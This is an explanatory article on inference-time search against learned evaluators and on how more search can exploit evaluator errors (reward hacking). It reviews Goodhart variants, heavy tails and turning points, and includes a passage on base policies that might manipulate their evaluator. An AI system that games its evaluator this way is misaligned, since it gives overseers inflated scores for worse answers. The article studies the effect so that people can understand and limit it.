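# Search against learned evaluators: what happens to a fixed model's aims as inference compute grows

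## Searching with a learned evaluator while the weights stay fixed

A language model uses a large set of numbers, its weights, to turn a piece of text into probabilities for what comes next. Developers can try to improve a trained model's answers by training it further, which changes the weights, or by leaving the weights fixed and using more computing power each time someone uses the model. The simplest way to do the latter is to have the model write many answers to the same question, have a second model score them, and return the highest-scoring one. Researchers call this inference-time search, or test-time search. Chess and Go programs use the same idea when they examine many continuations before choosing a move, and so do many translation systems.

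The method often works well. An OpenAI post on the mathematics of the technique gives the example of WebGPT, a question-answering system that browses the web. Picking the best of 64 sampled answers beat a version of the system trained further by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. This may be partly because the best-of-64 system could visit many more websites.

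An answer can score highly because it is good or because the evaluator made an error, and a search for high scores finds both kinds. High scores usually come from good answers when there is little search, but with much more search they can come mostly from errors, so that scores keep rising while the answers get worse. This is called overoptimisation, and the amount of search at which answer quality peaks is called the turning point.

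### The base policy and the evaluator

The base policy is the model's distribution over outputs before any selection. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and draws each one from a distribution that depends on the prompt and the tokens so far. Multiplying the token probabilities gives the probability of the whole response. Sampling a thousand responses to the same question gives mostly typical responses and a few strange ones.

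The evaluator is a learned model that scores outputs or parts of outputs. Search maximises this score, called the proxy score. The true score is how well an output serves the purpose people have for it, whether or not anyone can measure that. *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) sets up the problem this way, with a fixed policy, a true reward that is typically unavailable, and an approximate reward model that stands in for it.

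Searches use a learned evaluator instead of the true score mostly because the true score is too expensive to obtain. A person has to check carefully whether a response is helpful or factually accurate, and a search over a thousand candidates would need a thousand such checks for every question. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) needed so many quality judgements for *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. Some tasks allow automatic checks, such as running a program against tests, but these cover only outputs that a machine can verify, and usually only a narrow part of what makes an output good.

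So developers train a model to predict the judgement. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual recipe for a reward model, the kind of evaluator that predicts human preferences. Annotators see two responses to one prompt and pick the better, since comparing two answers is much easier than writing an ideal one. In one of their examples the prompt asks who the South African president is; one response names Jacob Zuma, the other names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions can change, and the annotator prefers the Ramaphosa answer. The developers then take a pretrained language model, remove its output layer, attach a layer that gives a single number r, and fit it so that

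P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

A gap of 1 between two scores corresponds to a 73% chance that people prefer the higher-scoring response, and a gap of 2 to 88%. Only the gaps matter, because adding the same constant to every score does not change the fit.

A verifier estimates whether a solution to a problem is correct. A process reward model is a verifier that scores each step of a solution. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) trained one without human labels. The base policy continued the solution many times from each step, and the share of continuations that reached the right answer became the training target for that step. A step's score therefore estimates the chance of success from that point. A value network similarly estimates how a game will end from a given board position.

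### Three ways to search

Best-of-n is the simplest method. It draws n outputs independently from the base policy, scores each one, and returns the output with the highest proxy score. At n = 1 this is the base policy. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), which tested how well different scoring rules held up at n as high as 2,048, notes that changing the scores without changing their order makes no difference, because the method uses only the ranking. The gain in proxy terms comes mostly at small n. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that the winner beats a fresh draw from the base policy, by the evaluator's own scores, at most n/(n+1) of the time. This limit is 80% for four samples and 94% for sixteen.

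Beam search uses the evaluator before the output is complete. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* describes a version in which the base policy first proposes N candidate first steps. The process reward model scores them, the search keeps the top N/M, and the base policy writes M continuations of each one, bringing the total back to N. With N = 16 and M = 4, the search keeps four steps and the base policy writes four continuations of each. The cycle repeats until the solutions end or the search reaches a limit of 40 rounds, and a final selection step then chooses among the finished candidates.

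Best-of-n and beam search are closely related, and *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (2025) combines them in one algorithm with an adjustable setting for how often the verifier scores a solution in progress. In practice, they differ because beam search drops partial solutions and cannot return to them. If an early score is too low, the search can lose a partial solution that would have led to the right answer, and accurate scoring later will not recover it. He et al. show that this can happen even when no learned evaluator scores the intermediate steps. Their method uses the model's own estimated probabilities to select which partial outputs to keep, and uses the reward model only to choose among the finished ones.

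Tree search looks ahead along branching sequences of moves or steps before committing to one, using the evaluator's estimates to decide which branches to explore further. Monte Carlo tree search, the best-known form, repeatedly walks down the tree, favouring branches with high estimates or few visits, evaluates a new position at the end of the walk, and updates the averages along the path. Language-model researchers often use a simpler variant called lookahead search. To score a step, the base policy writes up to k further steps, always taking its most probable token, and the evaluator's score at the end becomes the score of the original step. Beam search is the case k = 0, and lookahead search takes roughly k + 1 times as much compute per candidate. Both *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* and *LATTS* (2025) present lookahead search as Monte Carlo tree search without the random exploration,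 which helps mainly while an evaluator is still learning. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) describes another variant that splits the search into separate subtrees and runs beam search inside each, so that one high-scoring opening cannot displace all the others.

The search budget is the amount of search a system does, measured by the number of samples, the width of the beam, or the number of positions it examines. Raising the budget does not change the weights of the base policy or the evaluator.

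### Goodhart's law and its four variants

Economists described the underlying problem long before machine learning researchers did. Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The best-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is a modern wording that Gao and colleagues trace to a 1996 essay by Keith Hoskin. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four different failures that the adage covers.

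Regressional Goodhart is the mildest form of Goodhart's law and the hardest to avoid. If the proxy equals the goal plus some noise, then selecting for a high proxy value selects partly for the goal and partly for noise that happens to raise the proxy. *Goodhart Taxonomy* gives the example of choosing basketball players by height. Height helps, but the best player may be only 6 feet 3 inches tall, and a random seven-footer in his twenties would probably not play as well. The seven-footer is still likely to be better than an average person, though not as good as his height would suggest.

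In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes into a region where the relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Suppose longer answers were always better in the data used to train a reward model. The reward model learns to give longer answers higher scores, and search then finds answers longer than any in that data, at lengths where adding more no longer helps. Gao and colleagues, who give this example, had seen models produce very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

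Causal Goodhart happens when someone intervenes on the measure in a way that doesn't affect the goal. For example, a teacher who changes pupils' grades raises the measure without teaching them anything. Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with its own aims. In the usual story, which may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

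Manheim and Garrabrant tie the regressional and extremal variants of Goodhart's law to selection alone and reserve the causal variant for cases where somebody intervenes. Best-of-n only selects from what the base policy already produces, so the causal variant should not arise under their definitions. Gao and colleagues use the term more loosely. In their example, informative answers tend to be longer, the reward model learns to favor length, and selection produces longer answers that are no more informative. They expect the result to look much like regressional Goodhart, so the disagreement seems to be mostly about labels. The adversarial variant matters more, but it would require a base policy that writes outputs to manipulate the evaluator, and Gao and colleagues thought their GPT-3-era models were too weak for that. They also warned that the trends they measured might break down once models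 become capable of it.

### Measuring how far selection moves the outputs

Comparing search budgets calls for a measure of how strongly a search selects. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, between the distribution of outputs after selection, π, and the base policy, π₀:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / π₀(y) ),

where the sum runs over all outputs y. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero if selection changes nothing, and it grows as selection favours outputs that the base policy seldom produces. OpenAI offers a helpful special case. Keep sampling until an output falls in some chosen set, and the KL divergence is minus the logarithm of the set's probability under the base policy. Insisting on an output from the top 1% costs log 100, or 4.6 nats.

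For best-of-n a short derivation gives the value. Replace each output by its rank u under the evaluator, written as a fraction: u = 0.9 means that the output scores higher than 90% of what the base policy produces. If ties have negligible probability, u is uniform between 0 and 1 for a single draw, with density 1. The winner of n draws has a rank below u only if all n draws do, which happens with probability uⁿ. Differentiating gives the density of the winner's rank, n·u^(n−1). Since selection looks at nothing except rank, the divergence between the two rank distributions is also the divergence between the two output distributions:

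KL = ∫₀¹ n·u^(n−1) · log( n·u^(n−1) ) du
= log n + (n−1) · ∫₀¹ n·u^(n−1) · log u du
= log n − (n−1)/n.

The last line uses integration by parts, which shows that the remaining integral equals −1/n.

The formula gives 0.64 nats at n = 4, 5.9 at n = 1,000 and 10.0 at n = 60,000. Past the first few samples, each doubling of n adds only about 0.7 nats. OpenAI therefore considers best-of-n suitable only for a small amount of optimisation. However, Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a comparable effect, so KL divergence is useful for comparing budgets within one method but works poorly across methods.

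Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula, which papers had quoted as exact for years, is in general only an upper bound. If a model has two equally likely outputs, best-of-n can at most return the better one every time, however large n becomes. That gives a divergence of log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The derivation above fails here because ties are common. The formula is close when every output is so improbable that n draws are unlikely to contain a repeat, as with long passages of text.

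### An example with three kinds of answer

To illustrate the effect, suppose 89.9% of the base policy's answers to a question are ordinary, with a true score of 0, and 10% are good, with a true score of +1. The remaining 0.1% have flaws that fool the evaluator, and their true score is −1. The evaluator correctly ranks good answers above ordinary ones but ranks flawed answers above both, with proxy scores of 0 for ordinary, 1 for good and 2 for flawed.

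By most standards this is an excellent evaluator. It misorders about one in 500 pairs of random answers from the base policy, so a developer who tested it on a few hundred comparisons might well see no errors.

Best-of-n returns an ordinary answer only if all n samples are ordinary, which has probability 0.899ⁿ. It returns a flawed answer if at least one sample is flawed, with probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ. Good answers take what is left, 0.999ⁿ − 0.899ⁿ. The expected true score is the probability of a good answer minus the probability of a flawed one:

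2·0.999ⁿ − 0.899ⁿ − 1.

| Samples (n) | Ordinary | Good | Flawed | Expected proxy score | Expected true score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.9% | 10.0% | 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 16 | 18.2% | 80.2% | 1.6% | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| 38 | 1.7% | 94.5% | 3.7% | 1.02 | 0.91 |
| 64 | 0.1% | 93.7% | 6.2% | 1.06 | 0.87 |
| 1,000 | 0.0% | 36.8% | 63.2% | 1.63 | −0.26 |

The expected true score rises with the number of samples, n, up to 38, then falls. An extra sample raises the true score if it is good and all the earlier ones were ordinary. If the search already has a good answer and the new sample is flawed, the search selects the flawed one and the true score drops by 2. Early on, the helpful case is far more common. By n = 38, only 1.7% of searches still lack anything better than an ordinary answer, so there is little left to gain, while the chance that the next sample is flawed stays at one in a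 thousand. Past about 600 samples, the system does worse than it would with no search, and as n grows without limit, the expected true score tends to −1.

The proxy score rises throughout, so anyone tracking it alone would see steady improvement. KL divergence wouldn't reveal the problem either, because it measures how far the outputs have moved but not whether they got better. If each kind of answer counts as a single output, the exact divergence is 2.2 nats at the turning point and 4.6 at n = 1,000. The formula gives 2.7 and 5.9, overstating the divergence as Beirami and colleagues describe.

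Liu and colleagues make the general point in statistical terms. A small average error in the evaluator does not guarantee a small error at the output the optimiser selects, which is the error that matters. The failure in the example is extremal. The proxy and true scores agree on 99.9% of the base policy's outputs but diverge in the small, highest-scoring fraction from which a strong search selects.

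Increasing the number of samples from 38 to 1,000 changes no weights in the base policy or the evaluator, and the rule for picking a winner stays the same. Yet a user who saw only the answers would see the system go from nearly always giving good answers to mostly giving flawed ones. Has the aim of the whole system changed, or only how well it achieves an aim it had from the start?

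## When choosing the top score stops helping: noise, tails and turning points

The evaluator in the example with three kinds of answer made a systematic mistake by giving its highest scores to the worst answers. Most evaluators also make random errors unrelated to quality, and these errors cause the milder, regressional form of Goodhart's law.

### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that the option with the highest estimated value tends to turn out worse than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased (right on average). In their illustration, three options each have a true value of zero, and each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the chosen option falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average.

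The highest estimate is never below the estimate for the truly best option, so on average it is at least what that option is worth. The chosen option can't be worth more than the best one. On average, the highest estimate is therefore at least the chosen option's true value, and it is strictly higher whenever errors can change which option is chosen.

Real differences between the options shrink the effect. Smith and Winkler reported in a 2007 correction to their paper that the expected disappointment falls to 0.54 when the true values are 1 apart and to 0.07 when they are 3 apart. The original paper gave 0.22 for a gap of 1, so the disappointment falls more slowly as the gap widens than they first thought. It grows with the number of options. The highest estimate averages 2.04 with 30 equal options and 3.24 with 1,000. Beam search chooses at every step, so the problem can recur within one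 answer.

But an option can fall short of its estimate without being a worse choice than the alternatives. If three options are equally good, choosing the one with the highest estimate does no harm. The curse makes the winner's score a poor guide to its quality, but leaves open whether a larger search finds better answers.

### Normal noise only wastes search

Suppose the proxy score is the true score X plus an independent error Z, and both are normally distributed with mean zero. Gao and colleagues give the average true score of an output whose proxy score is p:

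E[X | X + Z = p] = p · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

If quality and luck have equal variance, each contributes half of any proxy score on average. The table applies this to best-of-n, in units of the true score's standard deviation.

| Samples (n) | Winner's proxy score | Winner's true score | True score with a perfect evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
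| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

At n = 100, the winner's proxy score is 1.77 higher than its true score, but the winner is still far better than a typical output. A perfect evaluator would reach the same true score with 16 samples. In general, the winner's true score is a fixed fraction of what a perfect evaluator would achieve with the same number of samples. That fraction equals the correlation between proxy and true scores, which is 0.71 here.

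A developer who knows the two variances can correct for the disappointment by multiplying every score by the slope. This doesn't change the ranking, so the search returns the same answer and the waste remains.

With noise of this kind, the slope is always positive, so a higher proxy score means a higher true score on average, and more samples always help. Gao and colleagues had measured true scores that rose and then fell, so they concluded that something other than this simple noise must be responsible. Their formula assumes normally distributed true scores. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Whether or Where?* that, for any distribution of true scores, the true score never falls as n grows if the error is independent of quality and has a log-concave density. A density is log-concave if its logarithm never curves upwards, which is true of the normal distribution and many others with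 thin tails.

### What heavy tails do

A distribution's tail describes how quickly extreme values become rare. With a normal distribution, fewer than 1% of the values above 4 standard deviations are also above 5. If the chance of exceeding x instead falls as 1/x³, about half of the values above 4 are also above 5, and 97% of those above 100 are above 101. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, use the standard definition: a tail is heavy if it falls more slowly than every exponential curve. (*Best-of-Tails*, a 2026 paper on choosing how aggressively to select, uses the term differently. For scores with a fixed maximum, *Best-of-Tails* (2026) describes a tail as heavy if many responses score close to that maximum.)

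Tails matter because a very high score can come from either a good answer or a large error. Suppose ordinary answers have a true score of 0 and good ones a true score of 1. The table shows how many times more likely a good answer is than an ordinary one to get a given proxy score.

| Proxy score | Normal error | Laplace error | Error with a 1/x³ tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | 2.7 | 5.1 |
| 6 | 245 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
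| 20 | 290 million | 2.7 | 1.2 |

With normal error, the probability of a lucky error falls by a larger factor with each further unit, so the higher the score, the better quality explains it. With Laplace error, which has an exponential tail, the probability falls by the same factor each time, so beyond a certain point higher scores carry no extra information. With the 1/x³ tail, the probability falls by a smaller factor each time, and an extreme score eventually indicates almost nothing about the answer.

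Kwa and colleagues study a search that accepts any output scoring above a threshold. They prove that if the error is independent of the true score and has a heavy tail, sufficiently heavier than the true score's, raising the threshold eventually brings the average true score back to that of the base policy. They call this catastrophic Goodhart. If the error's tail instead falls faster than any exponential and the true score has no upper limit, the average true score grows without limit. An earlier post by Kwa and Thomas, *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (2023), works through an example in which the true score first rises with selection and then falls back. Search stops helping once a high score is more likely to come from a huge error than from a good answer.

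Heavy-tailed error can cancel the whole benefit of search, but if the error is independent of quality, it cannot make search worse than no search. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, the technical appendix to that post, gives a short proof. For any fixed error, accepting only scores above a threshold means accepting only answers whose quality is above some level, which cannot lower average quality. This is true for every size of error, so it is true overall. Best-of-n behaves like a mixture of such thresholds, so the same result applies to it.

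Kwa and colleagues also prove a result about KL divergence from the base policy, which developers often limit during reinforcement learning to keep a model's outputs where the reward model is accurate. If the base policy's proxy scores are heavy-tailed, some policy has an arbitrarily high average proxy score and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. It matches the base policy almost all the time and occasionally produces an output with an enormous score. With the 1/x³ tail, for example, a policy could raise the chance of a score above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a thousand. This adds about 1.5 to the average score, with a KL divergence of only 0.013 nats. So a small KL divergence doesn't rule out heavy exploitation of an evaluator's errors, although best-of-n cannot produce such a policy because n fixes how much it favours each rank.

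### Tail measurements on two reward models

Whether this matters in practice depends on the tails of real reward models' score distributions. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and a medium-sized one, Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and with Starling they also scored 16,000 short texts written by the chat model Llama 7B-chat. Pythia's scores on random tokens looked roughly normal, as did Starling's scores on the Llama texts. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with an outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. They gave more weight to the Llama texts, which are much closer to what a real base policy produces, and judged Starling's tail to be light.

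Random sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so they also used an optimisation method to construct token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for Llama's texts, and Llama would almost never write it. A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time would be 13 nats from Llama, about as far as best-of-n goes with 1.7 million samples, and would raise the average score by only a few hundredths. The KL result requires enormous scores that a policy can reach while staying close to Llama, and this search did not find them.

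This is decent evidence against heavy tails in these two models, but a sample of 16,000 texts gives little information about outputs rarer than one in 16,000, and no search can cover all of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. Another limitation is that the researchers measured the scores, while the theorems about search concern the error. Kwa and colleagues argue that light-tailed scores strongly suggest light-tailed errors, since two heavy-tailed quantities would rarely cancel closely enough to leave a light-tailed score.

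Search should keep helping when a reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, so this finding does not explain why Gao and colleagues saw the true score fall. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors are not independent of quality. They also mention that OpenAI's reward models might have had heavier tails than the open ones they tested.

### Errors that depend on quality

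There are good reasons to doubt that an evaluator's errors are independent of an answer's true quality. The 2023 post notes that complicated plans are likely to have larger effects and also to be harder to evaluate. A reviewer commented beneath it that some errors do not behave like random noise. For example, smiling faces are usually a sign of happy people, but they would be no evidence of happiness in a world with more lifelike dummies than people. Dependence can also help, since some very good answers, such as formal proofs, are unusually easy to check.

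In the simplest form of dependence, the evaluator is less consistent on bad answers than on good ones, though its errors can still average zero at every level of quality. Gui and colleagues show that if the errors are normal but their spread varies with the true score, then as n grows, the winner's true score approaches the value where the errors are most spread out. If that value belongs to bad answers, search returns bad answers, even without heavy tails. In one of their simulations, the true score fell 1.94 standard deviations from its peak and finished below random selection. Search also failed in another simulation, even though the evaluator had a rank accuracy of 0.83.

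Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, work out the case where every answer is either correct or wrong. Best-of-n succeeds if the top-scoring correct answer beats the top-scoring wrong one. The highest of n normally distributed scores with mean μ and standard deviation σ is roughly μ + σ·√(2 log n). The mean matters most at small n, but the second term keeps growing, so the group with the wider spread eventually wins. If correct answers have the higher mean and wrong answers the wider spread, accuracy first rises and then falls towards zero. The top wrong answer catches up with the top correct one at roughly

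n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) ),

where c stands for correct and w for wrong. Yano and colleagues present this as a rough scale for the decline, not the exact turning point.

The formula is very sensitive to the spread of wrong answers' scores. The table varies only that spread, assuming that correct answers' scores have a standard deviation of 1 and average 1 point higher than wrong answers' scores.

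| Standard deviation for wrong answers | How often a correct answer outscores a wrong one | n* |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 76% | none |
| 1.2 | 74% | about 270,000 |
| 1.25 | 73% | about 3,000 |
| 1.5 | 71% | about 7 |

The middle column shows the accuracy that developers usually report for a reward model. This accuracy changes by five percentage points across the table, while search goes from never becoming harmful to becoming harmful almost immediately.

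Dependence between the error and the true value can also reverse the effect of the error's tail. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the tail of the error determines which form occurs. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption of independence. In one of its cases, the largest errors occur where the true value is lowest, and the true value then falls faster if the error has a lighter tail.

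The aim one would attribute to the whole system depends partly on whether the evaluator's errors are independent noise or vary with the quality of the answer. Under independent normal noise, the system looks like one pursuing the intended target inefficiently at every compute budget. But when errors are widest on bad answers, the system can show the same reversal as in the example with three kinds of answer.

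### One turning point or several

Could the true score rise and fall repeatedly as n grows? Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, offer a theorem that says no. Let Q(u) be the average true score of outputs at rank u, where u again runs from 0 for the lowest proxy score to 1 for the highest. The expected true score of best-of-n is then

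V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · n·u^(n−1) du.

The theorem covers best-of-n and any other selection method whose strength is set by a single parameter, provided it meets two conditions. Increasing the parameter must shift probability towards higher ranks, meaning that the ratio of the new density to the old one increases with rank. The derivative of the log density with respect to the parameter must also increase with rank. For best-of-n, this derivative at rank u is 1/n + log u, which is negative below the rank e^(−1/n) and positive above it. Raising n slightly therefore moves probability from outputs below that rank to those above it. This rank is 0.37 when n = 1, 0.90 when n = 10 and 0.99 when n = 100. The theorem's last assumption is that true scores are bounded.

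According to the theorem, under these conditions V(n) rises throughout, falls throughout, rises to a single peak and then falls, or falls to a single trough and then rises. The table describes these four regimes for answers that are either correct or wrong and have normally distributed scores. The conditions for each regime come from the results of Yano and colleagues.

| Regime | Higher average score | Wider spread of scores | Accuracy as n grows |
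|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonic improvement | Correct answers | Correct answers, or equal | Rises towards 100% |
| Reward hacking | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Rises, then falls towards zero |
| Reward grokking | Wrong answers | Correct answers | Falls, then rises towards 100% |
| Immediate decline | Wrong answers | Wrong answers, or equal | Falls towards zero |

Khalaf and colleagues separate the regimes by the slope of Q at the lowest and highest ranks. The slope at the highest ranks determines what happens at very large n. The slope at the lowest ranks is less useful because it describes n close to zero, and a real search starts at n = 1. Yano and colleagues show that adding a second sample helps if correct answers outscore wrong ones more than half the time.

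Khalaf and colleagues' theorem has four possible outcomes, one of which is monotonic improvement in the true score, as happens with independent normal noise. It therefore doesn't show that the true score must rise and then fall, although they named it "Inevitability of Reward Hacking" and their abstract describes this pattern as "an inevitable property" of best-of-n and similar methods. The true score declines at large n only if the very highest-scoring outputs are worse than those just below them, which depends on the evaluator.

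Even the weaker claim of at most one extremum needs a further assumption. The proof expresses the slope of V(n) as an average of the true score times (1/n + log u), a product that changes sign only once as u increases. It then applies a theorem of Karlin's, by which such an average changes sign no more often than the function being averaged. But the theorem requires that function to be fixed, and this product changes with n.

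A small change to the example with three kinds of answer shows that the gap matters. Suppose one output in a million is a good answer that scores above everything else, with the share of flawed answers reduced to make room for it, and outputs of the same kind have slightly different scores so that there are no ties. The expected true score still peaks at 0.91 with 38 samples. It then falls to −0.98 at about 7,000 samples, recovers to 0.26 at a million and reaches 0.99 at five million. The peak is therefore followed by a trough, and the example meets every condition of the theorem once 1 is added to all the true scores to make them non-negative.

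Gui and colleagues prove a version that avoids the problem. V(n) can have no more turning points than Q(u), because best-of-n can smooth out turning points but never create them. If Q has a single peak, V has at most one turning point, and a developer can safely stop at the first budget where another sample no longer helps. Khalaf and colleagues' tuning method, HedgeTune, also looks for a single turning point, so it needs the same assumption about Q.

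Gui and colleagues also checked how often declines happen. They used the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write 256 answers to each problem in two mathematics collections, MATH-500 and GSM8K, and scored the answers with four reward models. No combination showed a statistically clear decline when the reward models saw the question along with the answer. The Tulu reward model on MATH-500 was the only combination to show one when the question was hidden. Its accuracy peaked at n = 4, compared with n = 64 when it could see the question, and had fallen six percentage points by n = 256. The top 1% of answers by score had become less accurate than the average answer. Across 65 other combinations of task and reward model, with 32 answers per question, failures at the top of the ranking were rare and all came from code generation.

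These results are evidence against an inevitable decline, at least within the budgets tested. They cannot rule out a later decline, because a search with n samples depends mostly on the top 1/n of outputs, and a test with 256 answers per problem includes few outputs rarer than 1 in 256. In simulations by Gui and colleagues, the most heavy-tailed errors produced a clear decline by n = 512. A milder heavy-tailed error, a Student t distribution with 30 degrees of freedom, produced none by then, although their theory predicts that the true score will eventually return to the base policy's average.

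## How much search an imperfect evaluator can support

Whether more samples help depends on the evaluator's errors among the outputs it scores highest. Developers can rarely measure those errors well, but they can more easily measure the evaluator's average error. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) works out how much a search can achieve when developers know only that average.

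### Average error and policy coverage

Their measure of error is the mean squared gap between the proxy score and the true score, over outputs y that the base policy π₀ writes:

ε² = E[ (proxy score of y − true score of y)² ], with y drawn from π₀.

Developers usually train an evaluator on outputs like these, so it is reasonable to hope that ε is small, but a search returns outputs that the base policy seldom writes. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.05. The evaluator could be off by 0.05 on every output, or it could be exactly right on 99% of outputs and off by 0.5 on the other 1%, because 0.01 × 0.5² equals 0.05². In the second case, a search that returned only outputs from that 1% would have an error of ten times ε on every output it returned.

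How much this matters depends on how far a search has to move from the base policy to do well. Huang and colleagues compare the search with some better policy π*, and describe the distance by

C = E[ π*(y) / π₀(y) ], with y drawn from π*.

If π* is the base policy itself, C is 1. If π* produces only the best 1% of the base policy's outputs, in the same proportions as before, each of those outputs becomes 100 times as likely, so C is 100. When C is large, the base policy gives little probability to the outputs that the better policy π* produces, which is called poor policy coverage.

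By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the evaluator's average error on the outputs of π* is at most √(C·ε²). With C = 100 and ε = 0.05, the bound is 0.5, which equals the error on the bad 1% in the example.

Huang and colleagues then prove a limit on every method that samples from the base policy and looks at the proxy scores. Call the gap between the expected true score of π* and that of the method its regret. For any C of at least 16 that the base policy allows, and for any such method, there is a true score, an evaluator with error ε and a better policy with coverage no worse than C for which

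regret ≥ ¼·√(C·ε²).

| C | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.025 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 400 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

With ε = 0.05 and C = 100, the method can end up an eighth of the scale below the better policy. More computing power does not help, because many different true scores are compatible with the same evaluator and the same average error, and sampling cannot reveal which one is real. This is a worst-case bound, so a particular evaluator may do much better, and Huang and colleagues note that using mean squared error may make their bounds too pessimistic.

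### The guarantee for best-of-n

For best-of-n, Huang and colleagues prove an upper limit on regret. If true and proxy scores both lie between 0 and R, and n is at least a constant multiple of C·log(R/ε), then up to constant factors

regret ≤ R·C·log(R/ε)/n + √(n·ε²).

The term with n in the denominator accounts for the risk that no sample is as good as what π* would have written. It shrinks as n grows, and faster when policy coverage is good. The other term accounts for the evaluator's errors. Best-of-n makes no output more than n times as likely as the base policy does, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz argument, the average error on the outputs it returns is at most √(n·ε²). With ε = 0.05, that limit is 0.5 at n = 100. At n = 400 it reaches 1, which is the whole scale, so the bound no longer guarantees anything.

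The two terms balance at roughly

n ≈ ( R·C·log(R/ε) / ε )^(2/3),

and beyond this critical number the guarantee gets worse with every sample. At the critical number, the regret is at most about (R·C·ε²·log(R/ε))^(1/3). This is a weaker result than the general lower bound would permit. Making ε eight times smaller cuts the lower bound eightfold but cuts the best-of-n guarantee only about fourfold. Huang and colleagues show that a sharper analysis would not close the gap, since for every n there is a case where best-of-n really does this badly.

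The cause is that raising n finds better outputs but also exposes the search to more of the evaluator's errors, and a developer cannot adjust one effect without the other. Consider a better policy that copies the base policy 99% of the time and otherwise gives one excellent answer that the base policy writes once in a million. C is only about 101, yet best-of-n needs around 10,000 samples to find that answer 1% of the time, and with that many samples the limit on the error is 100·ε. If π* makes no output more than about C times as likely as the base policy does, as with the policy that writes only the best 1%, best-of-n with a well-chosen n matches the lower bound apart from a logarithmic factor. Huang and colleagues' algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, controls the two effects separately and matches the lower bound without that restriction.

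A more accurate evaluator makes more search worthwhile. The critical n grows as ε shrinks, and in the hardest cases any method needs on the order of 1/ε samples to reach the lower bound.

Huang and colleagues also prove that for any n above a small constant, some case has a regret of roughly √(n·ε²), but the case can differ for each n. The result therefore does not show that any particular evaluator must start to do harm at some budget, and it is consistent with the many reward models for which Gui and colleagues found no clear decline. The limits can also be loose. In the example with three kinds of answer, ε² is 0.009, because one output in a thousand has a proxy score that is 3 too high. At the turning point of 38 samples, √(n·ε²) is 0.58, but the system falls only 0.09 short of a policy that always gives good answers.

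### Judging by win rate

Adam Block, who worked on that paper, returned to the question a year later with different measures in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026). Sriraman and Block object that nobody observes a numerical true score for dialogue or creative writing, only which of two responses people prefer. Multiplying every proxy score by ten also changes the squared error greatly, but it doesn't change the ranking, which is all that best-of-n uses.

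They therefore measure the evaluator by its pairwise error, ε_pw, which is how often it disagrees with the true score about the better of two random outputs from the base policy, with half a penalty where only one of them sees a tie. They measure the search by its win rate, the share of comparisons in which its answer beats a fresh draw from the base policy by true score, again counting a tie as half. Regret is now a gap in win rate. Up to constant factors, they prove that for best-of-n

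regret ≤ n·ε_pw·log(1/ε_pw) + E_M, with M = n / log(1/ε_pw),

where E_M is the part of the better policy's probability that lies above M times the base policy's. They also prove that in the worst case no sampling method can beat the smallest value of M·ε_pw + E_M over all M. Best-of-n with a well-chosen n reaches this limit apart from a logarithmic factor, and it uses about as few samples as any method could.

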